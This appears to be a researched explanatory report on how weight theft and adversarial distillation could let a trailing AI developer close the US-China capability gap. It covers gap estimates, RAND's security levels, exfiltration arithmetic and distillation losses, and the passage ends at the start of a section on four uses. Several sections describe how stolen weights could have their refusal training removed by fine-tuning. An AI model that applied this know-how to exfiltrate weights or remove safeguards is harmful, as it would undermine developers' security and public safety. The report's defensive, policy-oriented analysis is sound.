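# Weight theft and distillation as shortcuts across the AI capability gap

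## What is the gap between AI rivals, and why is it assumed to close gradually?

A developer or state that trails in artificial intelligence (AI) can gain capability without doing the work that produced it. It can copy a leading model outright by stealing its weights, or it can use distillation, which means training its own model on the leading model's outputs. Both methods affect the gap between the leading developers, which are American, and their strongest competitors, which are Chinese. Governments and companies now plan around the size of that gap. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, put it at "only six to nine months", as quoted by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk.

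An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or computer code and produces more of the same. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers, stored in a file, that encode everything the model has learned. Training adjusts these numbers over weeks or months, on many thousands of specialised chips, until the outputs are good. Running the finished model is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can do it.

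The leading American developers mostly keep their models' weights private. They run these "closed" models on servers they control and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive outputs. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so the measured lags of open models and Chinese models are similar.

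Outsiders can test only the models they can access, and the strongest of these make up the public frontier. The internal frontier consists of the strongest models a developer has, released or not.

### From test scores to months

Testers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose answers a grader can check. The most quoted general scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch set the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

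Merging tests of unequal difficulty takes some statistics. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published the method behind its own scale, which it adapted from the scoring of exams. Give each model an unknown capability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ, and suppose that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The fitting procedure finds the values of θ and δ that best match the grid of successes and failures. CAISI scales the results so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a given task. In its spring 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, scored 800. GPT-5.5 therefore had roughly twelve times the odds of solving the same task.

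A gap in points is hard to plan around, so analysts convert it to months by dividing it by the rate at which the top score rises. The top ECI score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate, which is often rounded to 15. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 158. At 15 points a year, that 5-point gap puts Kimi K3 about four months behind.

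The gap in months can also be calculated directly from dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, counts the time between a model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. By this measure, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach its score of 51 on another composite scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 by then, and the 3.4 months don't measure how long Z.ai would need to reach that score.

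The lag is also hard to measure because developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score nearly always falls between two of the leader's. An analyst can compare it with the next model up, the next one down, or a smooth line drawn through the leader's releases; scaling01 prefers the line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Such choices change the estimated lag by months, even when the models are the same. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed one for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average gap of 8 points. To convert that gap into time, Epoch re-estimated the scores many times on randomly redrawn benchmark results. The lag is four months if the follower counts as level with any past leader that it beats in at least 5 per cent of those redraws, and six months if its best-estimate score has to be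 strictly higher. Dividing the 8-point gap by 14 points a year gives nearly seven months.

### The gap as measured in 2026

Two institutes have tested GLM-5.2 in detail. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general capability and cyberattack skills, while *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyberattack skills. *Open-weight models*, a running list from Epoch AI, has the newest dated results.

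| Source | Date | What it compares with the frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data for 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models, ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, ECI | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 |
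| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models, visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | 2026 | Best Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry an attack through many steps by itself, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier, so "4 to 7 months" describes only GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it warns against extending any of its findings to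 other capabilities. Its figure for open models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so on its tests the cyber gap had narrowed. But in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and neither open model had matched them.

The low estimates of the gap are probably less reliable than the high ones, because developers can tune a model to benchmarks that anyone can download, and those who are behind seem to do this more. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's suite, which includes unpublished tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares public and private benchmarks, concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch gives a similar warning about its own estimate of four months.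 Six to eight months is a fair estimate of the general gap for most of 2026.

Some accounts put the gap at nearly zero. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports the Stanford AI Index finding that the difference in performance has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. But a small percentage lead can amount to months, since Claude Fable 5's score of 163 against Kimi K3's 158 is also a lead of about 3 per cent and corresponds to four months. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, says that Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model. In the magazine's own trial, seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Because most models succeeded, the trial provides little evidence about differences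 in capability, though it does show a difference in price (Kimi K3 cost $11.91, Anthropic's Fable 5 $48.99).

By late November 2026 the gap looked wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. It conjectures that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American developers tighten their defences against distillation. However, the article treats Epoch's cyber figure as a general one, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its method. SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking, still had much the same order that month. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 73.62 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 61.46. Neither scale uses ECI points, so these differences can't be converted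 into months using the rule of 15 points a year.

These comparisons cover only publicly released frontier models and models that a developer lent to a government tester. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial and competitive reasons. At 14 points a year, each month that a leader holds back a finished model adds a little over one point to the real gap, unless the follower is holding something back too. Most Chinese developers have published their best models, so the gap between internal models is probably larger than the public one, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

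### Level, rate and the assumption of a gradual approach

An AI project is "seven months behind" if its best model is now as capable as the leader's was seven months ago. People also use the phrase as a forecast that the project will reach the leader's current level in seven months. That forecast requires an assumption about the project's rate, meaning how fast it improves by its own efforts. The measured gap only compares levels, meaning how capable each project's best model is now, so it isn't enough to predict when the gap will close.

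The usual assumption is that the gap closes at a rate set by inputs that change slowly, chiefly compute (the processing power a developer commands), talent and methods. Compute has the best record as a predictor, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the value of scaling it up the main lesson of the past decade. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together. Other observers expect China to speed up because of its engineers, its electricity or its data. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, answers that researchers mostly stay in the United States, that power cannot replace missing chips, and that developers in both countries train on largely the same internet. Both camps assume that the rate depends on some visible input, though they disagree about which one. A country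 can't double its stock of advanced chips or its research staff overnight, and an attentive rival would notice the attempt.

A follower that improves only slightly faster than the leader catches up gradually. Suppose the leader climbs 14 points a year and the follower, 8 points behind, climbs 16. The follower gains 2 points a year and draws level after four years. To catch up in one year, it would have to climb 22 points, more than 50% faster than the leader. The usual assumption is that outsiders could see a build-up before a spurt like that.

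The record fits this picture only loosely. SCSP estimates from Epoch's chart that the Chinese frontier was about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 points behind in November 2025. Some of this unevenness comes from the timing of releases. The gap is also smaller than compute would predict. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power, and researchers estimate that compute alone should leave China about 13 months behind, twice the measured gap. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation, though better engineering could explain some of it.

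Timing matters most near a threshold, a level of capability that changes what its holder can do. One such threshold is the ability to carry out major cyberattacks unaided. The longest attack AISI describes in its tests has 32 steps, from a first foothold to control of a simulated company network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 and then stalled. Models that stall at steps 11 and 20 get very different scores, but neither takes control of the network. A model that completes all 32 steps does, at least when nobody is defending the network. Another threshold is the automation of AI research. A project that crossed it could use its models to build their successors, so its rate of progress would rise along with its capability.

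Theft and distillation challenge the assumption that the gap closes gradually, because they could raise a project's level without changing the inputs that observers watch. A follower at 158 that stole the weights of a model at 163 would have a model at 163 as soon as it could run the file. Its chips, staff and published methods would look the same as the day before. The strong form of the claim is that the gap is discontinuous, because it can shrink in one step, and unknowable, because no outsider could tell that it had shrunk.

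The claim seems to hold better for theft than for distillation. A thief could take the weights of a developer's most advanced internal model and might never release them. Distillation requires collecting many outputs from a model the distiller can query and then training on them, and the resulting model is often released publicly, where testers score it. If Chinese developers have been distilling American models for years, the measured gap of six or seven months already reflects whatever they gained. That figure would not reflect a secret theft.

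## What does it take to steal a model's weights, and what does the thief gain?

A thief can steal a model's weights because they are an ordinary computer file that the owner has to keep on running, networked machines. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says the file for a leading model is several terabytes and calls its theft "non-trivial but possible". She heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

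A model's weights are hard to lock away because every group of chips that answers customers' requests has to hold them in memory, and so do the machines on which researchers study the model or train it further. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect the weights: training, research, the company's own use, public access through an API, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. Each setting may have its own copies, and a thief needs to reach only the least protected copy.

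### How long the file takes to leave

The time a file takes to leave a building is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

t = (N × b) / r,

where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the file), b is the number of bytes that each one takes up, and r is the outbound rate. The leading closed developers mostly keep N to themselves, so the figures here are illustrative. A model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each makes a file of 2 terabytes (TB). At 100 megabytes per second it leaves in 20,000 seconds, or a little under six hours. At 1 gigabyte (GB) per day it takes 2,000 days, about five and a half years, and by then the leader would have replaced the model many times over. A thief could halve both times by storing each number in half a byte, at some cost to the quality of the model's answers.

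Security engineers therefore want to limit how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, proposes hardware that physically enforces this limit. The limit still works when an intruder has got past every other defence undetected.

A cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the model's legitimate output. That is probably true of a model that a company uses only for its own research, and the draft standard suggests ways to reduce the traffic further, such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answer crosses the boundary. A popular product sends out far more. Suppose 100 million people each receive 1,000 tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, about four for every three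 words). At roughly four bytes per token, that is 400 GB a day, and a cap loose enough to allow it would also let a 2 TB file out in five days. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. The draft standard requires any transfer too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media, which then need guards of their own.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

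To find out who could steal weights, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior security staff at leading AI companies. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways someone could get closer to the weights or copy them, and sorted these into nine classes. Some are common in large break-ins, such as exploiting software flaws or using stolen passwords. Others involve suppliers, physical entry to a building, or employees whom the attacker bribes, extorts or plants. The list also includes distillation, although a distiller never accesses the weights file.

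The experts judged how likely a single operation using each route was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. They scored each route from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Eight of the 38 routes are probably feasible only for the top two classes, which consist largely of state services and the groups they sponsor. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers but much less about the strongest, which would include a rival state. The scores are therefore least certain for theft by a rival state, the kind that matters most to the capability gap.

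RAND then defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each would probably stop. The SL5 measures in this table come from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
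| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software through which staff can use the weights but not easily copy them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No outside network connection, separate enclaves for the weights |

The gap between RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, is larger than it may appear. SL4 addresses standard operations, which RAND defines as those a leading state could mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 addresses top-priority operations, for which Thiergart and colleagues assume the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A state that believed a rival's model to be decisive would presumably give its theft top priority, and SL4 is not designed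 to stop that. Even SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations.

### How well developers protect their weights in 2026

Outside observers place the leading developers at about SL3. Thiergart, who leads the task force behind the draft standard, estimated in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*) that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and some were well below that. She added that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, calls the companies' security "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but gives no source. Neither estimate is based on a published inspection, and RAND warns that deciding which real systems meet a level is difficult and even controversial.

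Until recently nobody had a detailed checklist to inspect against. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, says that developers either treat their buildings as ordinary data centres or improvise, and recommends adapting the existing catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards agency. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, has since done this. It sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to twelve months. A company that had few controls and started work when the standard came out would therefore reach SL3 some time in 2027, which would protect it against criminals and its own staff but not against states. NIST has also drafted its own security guideline for AI data centres.

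The developers have published some of their measures. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes one control from the SL4 list, which allows only approved programs to run. The report also describes limits on outbound bandwidth, but Anthropic enforces these in its network, while SL4 would require enforcing them in hardware. OpenAI's safety framework calls for extra security on models at its highest risk grade, even if OpenAI never releases them, though the essay finds the details vague or missing. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, is harsher about the companies' promises. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned, at the time of writing, only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties.

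Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. The think tank IAPS also says that the data centres now being built are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. According to its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, many of them will be outside the West, where attackers can reach them more easily.

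Engineers know how to build stronger protection for models that have finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 building with strict internal partitions, links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND says that operators could build it today with proven technology. But its software is fixed, it has few connections and hardly anyone may enter, so RAND recommends it for national security work and emergency response rather than general use. The building also protects only inference, so a model that is still in training, or that researchers are taking apart to study, has to be kept somewhere more open.

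The draft SL5 standard does cover training and research, but much would have to change for developers to meet it. Each enclave must sit in a single building, which may rule out training one model across several sites. Current chips lack some of the protection the standard requires. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the host computer's processor to keep their memory isolated. Chip makers take years to add new features, and Nevo expects full-scale SL5 sites to cost tens of billions of dollars. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Until then, a capable state that made weight theft a top priority would face defences that were not designed to stop it.

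### What the thief has the next day

Once the file is on a rival's servers, RAND considers the rival to need only the model's architecture, meaning how the weights combine, and enough computing power for inference. RAND does not regard the architecture as much of an obstacle, because a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights, and because it is a small piece of information that many employees know.

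Once the stolen model is running, the rival has the leader's level of capability and should get about the same scores on the same tests, except where the leader's scores depended on a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The rival also avoids the cost of training, which RAND reports as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Toner adds that the rival avoids months of research by a world-class team.

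A thief who has the weights can also use the model in ways a paying customer can't. Some of the developer's safeguards run on its own servers, where the company monitors how customers use the model, blocks some requests and closes accounts. These don't apply to a stolen copy. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training is stored in the weights. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, warns that anyone with the weights could remove these refusals and distribute an unrestricted version "at scale", and Thiergart makes the same point. This is done by fine-tuning, a short course of further training on chosen examples. The thief may not even need to fine-tune the model, because developers keep versions without trained refusals for their own safety tests, and those are also files on a server that could be stolen.

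The same technique lets the thief adapt the model to a new language, to military documents or to attacks on a particular kind of network. The thief can also train other models on the stolen model's outputs, and the owner cannot cut off the supply. Access to a model without its weights does not guarantee any of this. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's account, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, but Anthropic kept the weights and could still cut off the group's access.

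### What stays behind

Weights are the result of a training process and contain little information about how to repeat it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as informal, that they reveal the architecture "but not much else". His one exception is that a thief might be able to extract trade secrets by questioning the model if the developer trained it on internal company documents. Otherwise the thief lacks the training data, the sequence of steps that turned the data into a capable model, and the people who know which steps failed. These determine how good the next model will be, so the theft raises the rival's current capability but barely changes its rate of progress.

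The thief may also lack the software that makes a large model cheap to run. In another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) count such methods among a developer's secrets. Some store the model's numbers less precisely, and others send each request through only part of the network. Without the leader's versions, a thief would get the same answers but pay more for each one. A competent engineering team could probably close much of this gap eventually, since both kinds of method are public in outline.

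Chips are harder to replace. How many the thief needs depends on how many copies of the model it wants to run, and a small calculation with assumed numbers shows the scale. Give each chip 150 GB of memory and put eight in a server, so that a server holds 1.2 TB. Two servers then hold the 2 TB file with 0.4 TB left for the model's working memory. One copy needs 16 chips, and

number of copies = chips available / chips per copy.

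Almost any state could find the 16 chips needed to run one copy of the model. A follower with 100,000 chips to spare could run 6,250 copies, each handling many requests at once. A leader with sixteen times as many chips, in line with the estimate of American and Chinese computing power that 80,000 Hours quotes, could run 100,000 copies.

How much a chip shortage limits the thief depends on what the copies are for. Banerjee points out that a state short of chips could not profit by selling access to a stolen model, because the original owner would undercut it. The shortage would also hold back a state that wanted to use the model throughout its economy or civil service. But if one copy can take control of a company's network unaided, a few servers are enough for a few such attacks, so a state with fewer chips can carry them out too. Its chip stock then limits how many targets it can attack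 at once.

### How the prize ages

*AI Security Priorities* warns that weight theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is too strong for China, given the measured gap. A thief can gain only as much time as it was behind the stolen model. For the best Chinese developers, that is six to eight months on the public frontier, plus however far the leader's internal models are ahead of its public ones. The warning fits a state with no strong developer of its own, which might gain several years at once if it had the servers. Banerjee suggests that a thief might sell the weights to such a state for $100 million or more. He doubts the price would hold while open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, since a buyer could download one of those for free.

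The advantage also shrinks as the leader keeps improving. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and both sides gain 14 points a year. The theft closes the gap that day. If the follower uses the stolen model but continues developing its own models exactly as before, they reach the stolen model's level after about seven months. By then the leader has gained another 8 points, so the gap is 8 points again.

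A follower would keep some of the gain if it trained the stolen model further or used its outputs to train a successor. It is hard to say how much, because a new generation usually starts with a fresh training run, whose quality depends on the follower's own methods and chips. To stay level by theft alone, the follower would have to steal each new model as it appeared. It may get only one chance, because the owner might tighten security if it noticed the first theft. Banerjee, however, suspects there would be many chances, because "security is hard".

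A stolen model falls behind as the leader builds better ones, but it keeps its capabilities. If it can help someone make a biological weapon in March, it can still do so in December. Its value for cyberattacks is less durable, since defenders can use newer models to find and fix the software flaws it would exploit.

### When a higher level becomes a faster rate

A stolen model might not lose its value over time if it is good enough at AI research. Banerjee imagines a developer with an unreleased model that makes its research five times faster. In six months, that developer does thirty months' work at the old pace, while a follower without the model does six, so the leader pulls another two years ahead. If the follower steals the model on the first day, its research speeds up too. It can then use that speed to build a better model, which speeds up its research again. Banerjee thinks this feedback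 would make it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to leap ahead, and that stealing a model without this effect may not be worth much.

The draft SL5 standard starts from the same concern. It is mainly meant for a developer close to fully automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that, at that point, a model's most valuable use is inside the company rather than in sales to customers. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The best model to steal would then be an internal one that outsiders have never tested. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for the strictest security on internal models first because they are probably the most capable and some have no safeguards.

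The main objection is that research needs chips as well as ideas. Someone has to think of a change and write the code, and then a computer has to run an experiment to see if it works. A stolen model speeds up the first part. The second part takes as long as the follower's chips require. If experiments take up a share s of the research cycle, and the model makes everything else m times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

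1 / (s + (1 − s) / m).

With m at 20, research goes only 1.9 times faster if experiments take half the time, but almost seven times faster if they take a tenth. The argument therefore depends on s, the share of time spent on experiments, and AI research near the frontier uses a great deal of computing power.

The objection becomes stronger when the leader has more chips. Suppose a follower's research cycle takes a week of thinking and coding and a week of experiments, while a leader with sixteen times the chips finishes the same experiments in a sixteenth of a week. Before any automation, the leader is only 1.9 times as fast, because both spend a week thinking and coding. If both then use the model that makes this work twenty times faster, the follower's cycle drops to 1.05 weeks and the leader's to about 0.11. The leader is now about nine times as fast, even with identical weights, because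 chips are the main remaining difference between the two. The follower still gains from the theft, since without it the leader would be almost eighteen times as fast.

These numbers overstate the leader's advantage, because a developer can't always finish an experiment sixteen times sooner with sixteen times the chips, and because the leader uses many of its chips to serve customers. On the other hand, the calculation omits the chips the follower would need to run its thousands of artificial researchers, which would leave fewer for its experiments.

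Defenders of Banerjee's view can reply that faster research also reduces the computing power needed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain each year. They point to DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones on several tests in early 2025 despite far smaller training runs. But DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covers only the final run, and outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The savings came from a large programme of experiments, and a stolen model would not speed up that part of research.

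The objection changes the likely outcome but doesn't defeat the argument. A follower with far fewer chips could not match the leader's rate of improvement by stealing a model that automates research. It would probably improve much faster than before but still fall further behind. If the two had similar numbers of chips, the theft could make them equal in both capability and rate of improvement.

### Stealing the methods instead of the model

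A follower with plenty of chips might gain more by stealing methods than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems more efficient or more capable. Some apply to the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after that run or make it cheaper to use. They write that weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", while an insight gives a "generative advantage" that carries over from one model to the next.

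Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A rival that stole the method before publication would not have gained a model it could run right away, but it could have made all its later language models much more useful. Stealing insights therefore speeds up the follower's progress without immediately raising its capabilities.

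Insights are also much harder to guard. A cap on outbound data can delay the theft of a 2 TB file for years, but it won't stop someone from sending a sentence. Toner notes that an algorithmic secret may be no longer than that, and that researchers take such secrets with them when they change employers, sometimes across borders. Weights are stored on a limited number of servers, whereas insights appear in code, documents, chat messages, slides and conversations. The intruder who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 obtained information of this kind and, as far as anyone has reported, no weights.

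Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt RAND's earlier scale to the theft of methods. With help from 20 experts, they identify 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. The experts rated attacks through people, such as casual conversation with an employee, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. The main defence is therefore to divide knowledge so that few people know a whole method. The two lowest levels amount to good corporate practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues foresee isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication at the two highest, which would slow the developer's own research. A developer may reasonably decide to guard its weights against states and its methods only against ordinary criminals, but a state could then steal the methods more easily than the weights.

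The value of a stolen training method depends on the thief, who needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it at all. The history of older technologies also suggests that written instructions often leave out things that practitioners know. Any advantage is temporary, lasting years for some insights but only weeks for others when a rival finds the same trick or a better one replaces it.

The gain from theft is also limited, because theft can at most make the follower's methods as good as the leader's. At a threefold gain in efficiency per year, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would need methods about two and a half years ahead of the leader's to make up for the shortage. Even a complete theft might add little for a follower whose methods are already close because it reads the same papers and hires from the same universities.

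Banerjee expects that an attacker able to reach the weights has probably also taken many of the algorithmic secrets. Such an attacker would start at the leader's level with the leader's methods, and how long it stayed there would depend mostly on its engineers and chips.

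## How does distillation carry capability from one model to another?

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The two can differ in size and design, because the student copies the teacher's behaviour and not its weights. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) treat a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network can learn. They wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one small enough to serve many users cheaply. Developers still do this with their own models. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

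### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score z and then converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues add a setting called the temperature, T, to the usual conversion:

q_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T).

At T = 1 this gives the model's normal probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so that unlikely tokens get a larger share.

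Suppose the teacher has to complete "She poured the tea into a ..." and knows only three words.

| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 6 | 87.9% | 70.5% |
| glass | 4 | 11.9% | 26.0% |
| shoe | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% |

A student trained on one sampled word will probably get "mug", and learns only that "mug" fits. The full distribution also shows that "glass" is a reasonable alternative and "shoe" is nearly absurd. At T = 1 the teacher would produce "shoe" about once in 460 samples, so a student learning from samples would need hundreds of completions of this one sentence to estimate how unlikely it is. Raising the temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to influence training.

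The student then minimises a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones:

L = w × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − w) × (−log r_c).

Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and r_c is the student's probability, at T = 1, for the correct answer c. The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second rewards the correct answer where the distiller knows it, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving it much less weight than the first. Raising the temperature reduces the first term's effect on the student's training by a factor of roughly T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate.

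The experiments in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" predate large language models, but they show how much information a model's output probabilities hold. A large network for reading handwritten digits made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits. In speech recognition, a single model was 58.9 per cent accurate, and ten such models combined were 61.1 per cent accurate. One model of the same size, trained to match the combined probabilities of the ten,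 reached 60.8 per cent.

### What an outsider can copy

An outsider usually gets much less than this. The industry body that the leading developers set up explains the difference in the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Authorised distillers can often use the teacher's probabilities or its internal activity, while adversarial ones often have only its outputs. If an API returns nothing but text, the distiller has to treat each token the teacher wrote as though it had a probability of 1. The loss becomes

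L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_(t−1)),

where x is the prompt and y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. This is ordinary next-word training, the same procedure that developers apply to web pages, with the teacher's answers as the text. Epoch AI points out that calling it distillation stretches the original meaning of the word, but this is now the common usage.

The outsider can recover some of the missing information by collecting more answers. The teacher samples each token in proportion to its probability, so over many answers the token frequencies approach the full distribution. Someone who has stolen the teacher's weights or uses an open-weight teacher doesn't need the extra answers, because they can compute every probability directly.

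They can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt and the teacher's probabilities are used to score every token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the method's spread among developers who own their teachers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers. Alibaba reported that for its Qwen3 models, the method took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. The student learns faster because it gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole attempt.

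Learning from the student's own attempts matters most on long tasks. A student that has only imitated finished answers has trained on few of the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it hasn't learned to recover from them. If it makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, it has a 90 per cent chance of completing ten steps without one, but only a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a way for outsiders to get around this. The student consults a teacher that returns only text, and training then uses what the student learned from the consultation to help score the student's own attempts. The full method scored 59.8 on long tasks, compared with 55.4 when the student only imitated the teacher's responses and 52.1 when it learned from its own successes without consulting the teacher. Imitation therefore delivered 3.3 of the 7.7 points that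 the teacher added. This suggests that an outsider can get more from a text-only teacher than copying provides, but has to run the student through the tasks to do it.

### Four uses in a modern pipeline

Developers train a language model in two phases. Pre-training on a very large amount of text produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but answers questions poorly. Post-training then refines the base model, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, identifies four ways to use another developer's model in this process.

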